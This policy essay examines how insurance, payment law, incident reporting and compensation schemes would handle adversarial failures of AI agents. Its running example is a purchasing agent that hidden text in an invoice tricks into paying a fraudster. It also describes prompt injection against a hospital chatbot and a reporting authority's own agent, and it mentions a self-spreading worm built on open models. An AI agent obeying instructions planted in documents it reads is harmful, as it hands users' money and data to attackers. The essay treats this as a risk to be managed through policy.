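Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured companies against declining model performance since 2018, and the start-up Armilla covers losses from false outputs. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen of the products and exclusions were new AI policies or extensions, six were older types of insurance, and six were actual or expected exclusions. Three people separately coded each combination as covered, excluded, unclear or not addressed.

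The researchers relied on public material and counted a danger as covered if a product page named it. They warn that this measures what insurers advertise, so a stricter reading of contracts would find much less cover. One example they give of unclear wording is whether a prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System" under a cyber policy.

A policy that pays when a model performs worse than promised can avoid that question, because the policyholder only has to show that the model performed poorly. But an agent that pays 9,999 invoices correctly and one wrongly may still meet its target. A policy for errors by AI agents would suit the workshop better, if it does not exclude losses from fraud.

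### Is a prompt injection a "security failure"?

Cyber policies often pay for data breaches and interruptions only after a "security failure" or "unauthorized access", and insurers define these terms differently. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) points out that an AI agent may begin with valid credentials and authorized access. If it then exposes confidential data by itself, the company has a loss, but there may be no intruder. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) quotes Armilla's chief executive on the same difficulty and says that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording.

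A prompt injection should be an easier case, because an outsider did interfere. Coalition, a cyber insurer, describes an attacker getting a hospital's chatbot to reveal patients' records as a security failure. It also warns that older policies without clear wording may not adequately cover such attacks. One insurer's example does not bind another, but it is evidence that at least part of the industry thinks "security failure" can include an attack made entirely of words.

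Many insurers now add wording to confirm that AI does not remove cover. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure under this wording. This helps the hospital, whose data leaked. It helps the workshop less, because the insurer can accept the wording and still deny that following instructions in an invoice was a security failure.

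Cover is least certain when no tampering is found. Carrier Management reports that some insurers may treat a costly decision by an AI agent working as designed as a non-cyber event. The policyholder would then have to try claiming under its professional or crime insurance. Morgan Lewis recommends keeping logs of an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals, which could help show which policy applies.

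### Whether the agent's payment was authorised

The workshop gave the purchasing agent permission to pay invoices, and the bank received a valid instruction. Under European payment law, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the agreed way, so the bank will probably argue that this payment was authorised. The workshop can reply that it consented only to paying suppliers. That argument is stronger against the software company than against the bank, which could not see the limits of the agent's instructions. Banks may also contract out of some of the law's protections when the customer is a business.

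A small enough British workshop could try the refund scheme, which covers the smallest businesses, although the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* lists "business transactions" as excluded. But the scheme is for people whom a fraudster deceives into making a payment, and here the fraudster deceived only the software. A bank could therefore refuse a refund under the older rules on theft because the payment was authorised, and under the newer rules on scams because no person was deceived. The sensible solution is to treat deceiving a customer's agent as deceiving the customer, but the regulator's definition does not mention AI agents.

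American consumers face a similar problem. If hidden text led a household's bill-paying agent to send money to a fraudster, the family could argue that the fraudster had initiated the transfer without authority by writing the text. The bank could answer that the family had used the agent as a tool and so made the payment themselves. The federal limits do not protect businesses. Under American commercial law, a business usually bears the loss if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The bank may also rely on the account number if it does not know that the payee's name does not match.

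Crime insurance may be the workshop's best chance of compensation. In two American cases, a fraudster posing as a supplier sent new bank details and employees paid the wrong account. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the oil company Apache was not covered, because the fraudulent email was only incidental to a payment that staff had authorised. In 2018 another appeals court held that an insurer had to cover a manufacturer, American Tooling Center, for about $834,000. Apache's insurer relied on the human decisions between the email and the payment. An AI purchasing agent may pay without any such decisions, which makes it easier to argue that the fraudster used a computer to cause the transfer.

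| Possible source of the 4,000 euros | Known attacker | Unknown attacker | No tampering found |
|---|---|---|---|
| British refund scheme, if the workshop is small enough | Arguable, since only software was deceived | Arguable, with the hidden text as evidence | Probably nothing |
| Cyber policy | Depends on "security failure" and on cover for stolen money | The same, with more room for dispute | Probably nothing |
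| Crime policy covering computer fraud | Good prospects | Good prospects | Probably nothing |
| Policy for errors by AI agents | Pays unless it excludes fraud | Pays unless it excludes fraud | Good prospects |
| General liability policy | Nothing, as there was no injury or property damage | Nothing | Nothing |

Even a policy that covers the payment may have a deductible of several thousand euros, in which case the workshop would recover little or nothing.

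## Reporting and compensation if adversarial failures became common

A deductible or a dispute about the cause can easily cost more than the workshop's claim is worth. If such losses happened thousands of times a year, companies, regulators and insurers would need a routine for handling them. Nobody knows whether adversarial failures will become that common. The figures introduced below with the word "assume" are invented for the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

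### How much attackers would pay

Assume that AI systems in some country cause 10,000 harmful failures a year, and that each costs its victim 2,000 euros on average, or 20 million euros in all. Assume that outsiders deliberately cause 60% of the failures, that somebody identifies the outsider in 5% of those cases, and that half of the identified outsiders can pay. If the average loss is the same in every group, attackers pay

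20,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 300,000 euros,

or 1.5% of the total. The other 19.7 million euros falls on victims, companies, insurers or the public.

| Changed assumption | Total loss (euros) | Attackers pay (euros) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 300,000 | 1.5% |
| Outsiders cause all the failures | 20 million | 500,000 | 2.5% |
| Every identified outsider can pay | 20 million | 600,000 | 3% |
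| Identification rises to 20% | 20 million | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Identification rises to 100% | 20 million | 6 million | 30% |
| 20,000 failures a year | 40 million | 600,000 | 1.5% |
| Average loss of 4,000 euros | 40 million | 600,000 | 1.5% |

The attackers' share depends most on how often they are identified, because that rate starts so low that it could in principle rise twentyfold. Even then, attackers would pay less than a third of the loss, since 40% of the failures have no attacker and half of the attackers have no money. The result changes only a little if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. At 3,000 euros per attack and 500 per ordinary error, the total loss is still 20 million euros and attackers pay 450,000.

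Identifying more attackers would also be expensive. Investigators would have to examine all 10,000 failures because they would not know in advance which ones were attacks. If each forensic investigation cost 1,000 euros and the work raised the identification rate from 5% to 20%, they would spend 10 million euros to collect an extra 900,000. The money might be better spent on cases that look like the work of one prolific fraudster, whose arrest would prevent further losses.

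The number of failures matters more to victims as a group than any of the percentages. Preventing 150 of the 10,000 failures would save as much as all the attackers together pay. A design change that prevented 1,000 would save 2 million euros.

The same figures give a rough idea of how many failures would go uncompensated under an attacker condition. A scheme that paid only when somebody had identified the attacker would cover 300 failures. If the scheme instead accepted good evidence of an attack, and such evidence survived in half of the attacks, it would cover 3,000 failures and leave out 7,000, including 3,000 real attacks.

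### One report for every failure

If adversarial failures became common, a reporting system should start from what a company can see on the first day of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines an incident as an event that caused real harm or could have done so, which is a suitable working definition. A law would also need thresholds, but its reporting trigger would not need to mention attackers. The company would state on the form whether it suspected an attack. It could answer "don't know" and change its answer later without filing a new report.

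In June 2024, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed a single voluntary national hub in the United States, probably run by NIST, to which AI companies would report failures, accidents and security breaches. Because reporting would be voluntary, the hub would probably miss many of the failures that companies find most embarrassing.

The standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. *When it comes to AI incidents* proposes two ways to make the framework useful to security teams. It could include extra fields for attacks only, or it could flag attacks and send them into a parallel process. Either could work, but extra fields are better for incidents with an unknown cause, because nobody has to choose a process before knowing the cause. The post also recommends a clear path for reclassifying a safety incident as a security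 incident. In the payment case, the workshop would report a wrong payment, and the software company would add the security fields if it later found hidden text in the invoice.

The American state laws on frontier models require reports to contain little more than a date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. They sensibly suggest that a law can cover many kinds of event if each report is short, and can save demanding disclosures for a few. If writing a full report would get in the way of limiting the damage, a company could send a simple notice first and the details afterwards.

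Pustozerova and colleagues used input from 23 experts to list what investigators need to know about a compromised agent. Several pairs of fields in the list record both what the agent could do and what it did.

| Field | What it would hold in the payment case |
|---|---|
| Data provenance | The invoice file, its sender, and copies of the web pages the agent opened |
| Data read and written | Anything the agent saved for later, such as a new account number for the supplier |
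| Theoretical autonomy | The largest sum the agent could pay without asking |
| Effective autonomy | Whether anyone confirmed this payment |
| Available tools | Email, browser and bank account |
| Effective tool use | The exact payment instruction and the bank's response |
| Delegation chain | Whether the owner, an employee or another agent started the task |
| Trust boundaries | Whether the agent was supposed to treat text in invoices as information only |

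Reports on systems made of several agents need further fields, such as which agents took part and what messages they exchanged. The list was written for attacks, but Pustozerova and colleagues think the description of the agent could also serve for accidents. That seems right, since every row of the table would also help explain a misread digit.

They leave open which fields should be compulsory. A workable rule would have the developer keep all of this information but report only a small part unless an authority asks for more. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that the law specify what data frontier developers must preserve. The same duty would be useful for purchasing agents, because the workshop is unlikely to save the web pages its agent visits unless the software does so automatically.

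Two of GovAI's six other recommendations would expand reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI also recommends more reliable agent attribution, meaning a way to tell whose agent carried out an action. This would have helped Hugging Face trace the July breach to OpenAI. It would not help the workshop, because the workshop's own agent made the payment and the stranger behind it only wrote some text.

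### A confidential annex for working attacks

The public part of a report should describe the harm and the precaution. A confidential annex should contain any input that others could reuse, details of the vulnerable component, and the status of the repair.

A cybersecurity agency is the obvious choice to keep the annex, because it already handles software flaws in this way. It would need to let product regulators see the annex for their own tests. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to warn companies that may have the same vulnerability. For example, if five companies build purchasing agents on the same model, all five need to know about the hidden text, even if only one has reported a loss.

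The agency would also need to set a date for reconsidering each secret. For example, it might review every annex after 90 days and publish the method if developers had repaired the affected products or criminals were already using it widely. Flaws that developers cannot fully repair are harder to handle. The agency might withhold the exact wording of a prompt injection for years while telling every user to confirm payments to new accounts by hand.

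A central collection of thousands of working attacks would be worth stealing. To limit the damage from a theft, developers could keep most of the inputs themselves and give the agency only a digital fingerprint of each, which is a short code computed from the file. If the agency later asks for a file, it can compute the code again to check whether anyone has altered it. The agency would then need to hold the inputs only in serious cases, though it would depend on developers not to lose the rest.

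### Would the authority drown in reports?

Officials would have too many small failures to handle one at a time. If there were nine near misses for each of the 10,000 failures, there would be 100,000 events a year. Spending half an hour on each would take 50,000 hours, the work of about 31 officials at 1,600 hours a year each.

The authority would have less work if companies reported most events as periodic totals. This estimate assumes that 1% of the events are serious enough for an individual report and that each of those takes officials four hours. It also assumes that they spend one hour on each quarterly return from 500 companies and 400 hours on each of 20 in-depth investigations. The total would be 14,000 hours, or the work of about nine officials, with more than half of the time spent on the investigations.

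Each return should give the number of failures, near misses and uses, so that the authority can compare agents that do very different amounts of work. Arnold and Llerena give another reason for periodic reports, taken from the evaluation organisation METR. A company that has to report at release may rush its assessment, whereas a regular date removes that pressure. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, so that the companies that look hardest for problems do not suffer for finding them.

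Quarterly totals are dangerous because they delay reports. The fraudster described earlier, who put a working input into 50 invoices a day, stole 200,000 euros a day. Over 90 days that is 18 million euros, nearly as much as all the failures cost in the assumed year. So companies should have to report at once when they find that an input can reliably cause harm, or when the same kind of failure happens, say, five times in a week. The fraudster's 50 wrong payments would meet the second test on the first day, if somebody noticed them.

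GovAI recommends independent investigation of the most serious incidents and near misses, noting that the limited, voluntary review of the Hugging Face breach left important questions unanswered. Arnold and Llerena would give authorities investigative powers and a narrow power to adjust the reporting rules as they learn which events matter. An auditor whom a developer chooses and pays has an obvious conflict of interest. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for strong standards for documenting and minimising such conflicts.

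After an investigation, GovAI would require developers to plan a fix, have someone check that they carry it out, and share the lessons across the industry. Thieves stole Hyundai and Kia cars that already had the anti-theft update, which suggests adding a test of whether the fix stops the failure.

### Privacy and attacks on the reporting system

A purchasing agent's records may contain customers' names, bank details and private emails. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of disclosure for the public, engineers who want to reproduce a failure, and courts. They would keep narrative text out of standardised reports and use categories broad enough that many companies fall into each one. One such category is "small manufacturer, wrong payment below 10,000 euros", which is safer than "furniture workshop" because the latter could identify the victim when combined with the town and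 the date.

If attacks are reported only by broad category, readers can't distinguish a new kind of attack from an old one. A short written description in the confidential annex would be a reasonable compromise. For similar reasons, reports should identify the access credential the agent used without reproducing it.

People will also attack the reporting system. Pustozerova and colleagues describe several ways, some of which are easy to picture in the payment case:

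- A competitor can attack a company simply to force it to file a report, hoping that the report will reveal trade secrets.
- Sham companies can file false reports to work out what a real one has reported. Suppose the authority publishes total losses only when at least five companies have reported. Somebody sets up four sham companies, each of which reports a loss of 1,000 euros. If the published total is 54,000 euros, the fifth company lost 50,000.
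- If an AI agent helps to file or sort reports, text in a report may manipulate it. The hidden sentence that fooled the workshop's agent might fool the authority's agent too, and that one can read everybody's reports.

The authority can make the calculation with sham companies much harder by checking who is reporting and by adding small random errors to the totals it publishes. Such errors would barely affect statistics about thousands of failures. The safest rule for the authority's own AI agents is that no agent with access to other reports or to the internet should read an attachment. Attacks designed to leave no trace in the records are the hardest to prevent, and Pustozerova and colleagues treat the completeness of reports as an open research problem.

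Compensation claims offer a partial check on developers' reporting. If victims had to file a short report before an insurer or fund would pay, the authority could compare these reports with the developer's totals. If a developer reported three wrong payments in a quarter but 200 of its customers had each claimed compensation for one, the authority could ask it to explain the difference.

### Reports as evidence against the company

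A company's candid report may be used as evidence against it in a later lawsuit. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours (legal protections for people who meet certain conditions) for early, candid reporting. Herbosch and Bastians also want stronger incentives for voluntary reports to the EU's AI Office, because the scope of the duty to report is so uncertain.

Aviation provides a working model. Pustozerova and colleagues point to a 2014 EU regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, requires authorities to remove identifying details, and follows a principle called just culture, under which people do not suffer for honest mistakes they report but can still be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. Regulators can therefore require reports and still treat those who report leniently. But the principle mainly protects individuals, such as pilots and air traffic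 controllers. A developer that releases an agent without testing it on malicious invoices has made a business decision, and has a weaker claim to the same leniency.

Legal protection should probably cover the report but not the facts in it. A court could refuse to treat the report as an admission, and a regulator could waive fines for a company that reported promptly. The logs, the invoice and the test results would stay available to the claimant. Otherwise a company could hide its worst evidence by attaching it to a report, and the pedestrian would be worse off than under current disclosure law. Starting with a pilot, as GovAI suggests, is sensible because nobody knows how many more reports such protection would bring in.

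### Four ways to pay the victims

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) divides policies for harm caused by AI agents into ordinary liability (the stick), immunity for companies that accept audits and publish information (the carrot), and payments to victims without proof of fault (the net). Compulsory insurance can accompany any of them. In the assumed world, the three policies would distribute the 20 million euros very differently.

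#### Producer liability with recourse

The developer pays the victim, whether or not there was an attack, and may then try to recover the money from the attacker. EU law already works roughly this way for the pedestrian, who must first prove a defect. Lawmakers would have to extend it to cover the workshop's purely financial loss.

Developers would pay 20 million euros and recover 300,000. If their agents handle 200 million transactions a year, the average cost is about 10 cents per transaction. A developer whose agent fails less often would pay less. This arrangement gives developers a reason to prevent every kind of failure and to keep good logs. They would also have more reason than workshops to pursue fraudsters. No workshop will spend 10,000 euros to find someone who took 4,000, but a developer that has compensated 500 workshops for the same fraud has 2 million euros to recover.

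Disputes about defects could undermine the arrangement, because the two sides' legal fees would soon exceed the average loss of 2,000 euros. To avoid this, the law could presume a defect whenever an agent did something its user had not authorised, such as paying an account that nobody had confirmed. A small excess, perhaps 100 euros per claim, would still give the workshop a reason to check its invoices.

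#### A safe harbour for tested systems

Here a developer whose system has passed approved tests does not have to pay for its failures. The workshop loses its 4,000 euros and the pedestrian bears the cost of the broken wrist, unless a vandal is found who can pay.

If 8,000 of the 10,000 failures come from systems whose developers would take the tests, and preparing for the tests prevents a quarter of those failures, the total loss falls from 20 million to 16 million euros. But the tested systems still cause 6,000 failures, and the victims bear nearly all of the resulting 12 million euros in losses.

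The design rewards developers for passing the test but does little to reward their work afterwards, which is a serious weakness when attackers are looking for whatever the test left out. It also conflicts with NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks after release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, describes liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as its backstop. It also points out that the framework would let a developer release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. A safe harbour would be worse still if an unfinished test counted as a pass.

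A narrower version is easier to defend. Passing the tests could protect a developer from fines or punitive damages until its product's next major update, but it would still have to compensate the people the product harms.

#### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the developer cannot pay. The law could require developers to have insurance before selling agents that make payments or robots that use public pavements. The insurer would then pay the workshop or the pedestrian directly. The law would also have to forbid exclusions for AI, fraud and state-backed attackers, or policies would not cover the adversarial failures discussed here.

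This rewards care only if the premium reflects how careful each developer is. Suppose two developers' agents each process a million invoices a year. One developer holds first payments to new accounts and has 20 failures, while the other does not and has 200. At 2,000 euros per failure, they cause losses of 40,000 and 400,000 euros. An insurer that could not tell them apart would charge each 220,000 euros, before its own costs. The careful developer would pay more than five times the harm it causes, and the careless one would pay 180,000 euros less than the harm it causes. Shavell warned of this problem when insurers cannot observe care. Periodic reports of failures and uses would give insurers much of the information they need to distinguish between such developers.

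Insurers would still have to worry about many claims arriving at once. One hidden sentence could cost the users of a popular agent 40 million euros, twice the assumed total for the year. Compulsory cover would therefore need a limit per event, with the state or an industry fund covering losses above it.

#### An industry fund

Developers would pay a levy into a fund, which would pay victims fixed amounts regardless of fault. On the assumptions above, the levy would be about 11 cents per transaction after adding a tenth for administration. The pedestrian might receive less than a court would award, but within weeks instead of years. The fund would still have to check that the workshop's owner had not written the hidden text.

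A flat levy does not reward care, because careful developers pay for the failures of careless ones. A levy that rose with each developer's failures would reward care, but it would also encourage developers to hide failures, which is another reason to let victims report for themselves. The fund's great advantage is that it can pay victims when the developer is bankrupt or nobody can identify it.

| Design | Who bears the loss in the payment case | Who bears the loss in the robot case | Behaviour it rewards |
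|---|---|---|---|
| Producer liability with recourse | The software company, apart from a small excess | The manufacturer | Preventing failures and keeping evidence |
| Safe harbour for tested systems | The workshop | The pedestrian | Passing the test |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, then all insured developers through premiums | The insurer, then all insured manufacturers | Care, if premiums follow the record of failures |
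| Industry fund | All developers through the levy | All developers through the levy | Little, unless the levy follows the record |

In ARI's announcement of the report, Haykel favours combining the approaches rather than choosing one. For adversarial failures, a good combination would make the developer liable, require it to carry insurance, and use a fund for large simultaneous losses and for victims with nobody to claim from. Whoever compensated the victim could then pursue the attacker for the money. With an excess of 100 euros, the workshop would receive 3,900 euros whether the fraudster had confessed or remained unknown, or there had been no fraudster.

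### Small developers and open models

These duties would be hardest on small companies. A developer with four employees can fill in a one-page form, but it can't staff an office to explain its agent's delegation chains. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting easier. The agent's software could fill in most of the form from its own logs, and a person could check it.

Exempting small developers altogether would be a mistake. Matias and Zhang criticise New York's RAISE Act for selecting models by the money and computing power used to train them. They would look at how much an agent can do by itself, where people use it and which tools it has. By their criteria, a cheaply trained agent with access to a bank account deserves more attention than a huge model that can only write text. The frequency of routine reports could still depend on a developer's size, and developers whose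 agents do little work could report annual totals.

Anyone can download open models and run them on their own computers, so the original developer can't see how they are used and has no logs to report. Matias and Zhang write that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm that spreads by itself from device to device and adapts its strategy as it goes. They therefore want reporting to cover every company between a model and its users. If the software company built its purchasing agent on an open model, it would report the wrong payment, and the model's developer would have to answer for it only if the flaw turned out to be in the model.

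Compensation can follow the same chain. The EU's Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for the product's defects. A business that assembles its own agent from free parts is the hard case. If the workshop did this, it would in effect be its own developer, and there seems little reason for other developers to pay for its mistakes through a levy. A pedestrian knocked down by a home-made robot has a much better claim on the fund.

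### Bills before the US Congress

None of the American proposals that might introduce parts of this design has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, as of 17 September 2026, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) predicted that none of the bills then under discussion would pass that year. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

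Some proposals put accidents and attacks under one duty to report. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a June bill that would cover both safety failures and cybersecurity breaches. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, that version would have given developers 72 hours to report, and three of its four reporting triggers required no harm. The sponsors' press release, reproduced by Capitol Releases, also describes independent audits and requirements that vary with the developer's size.

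Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

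That last provision comes closest to the compensation rules above, and much depends on the word "unintended". If hidden text causes a payment, the developer and the workshop did not intend it, but the fraudster did. Unless the final text makes clear whose intention counts, defendants will argue that the liability covers accidents and not attacks. Trahan also published a separate bill on liability in October.

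Independent investigation has made less progress. Senator Markey's office published its *AI Accountability Agenda* in July, and none of its six headings, which include workers' power, children's safety and bias, is for a board to investigate AI incidents. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has moved faster than Congress on outside scrutiny. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could find weaknesses before an attacker does, but the developers will be hiring them. The deadline also may not apply to the company that supplied the workshop's purchasing agent, which may be far too small to count as a frontier developer.
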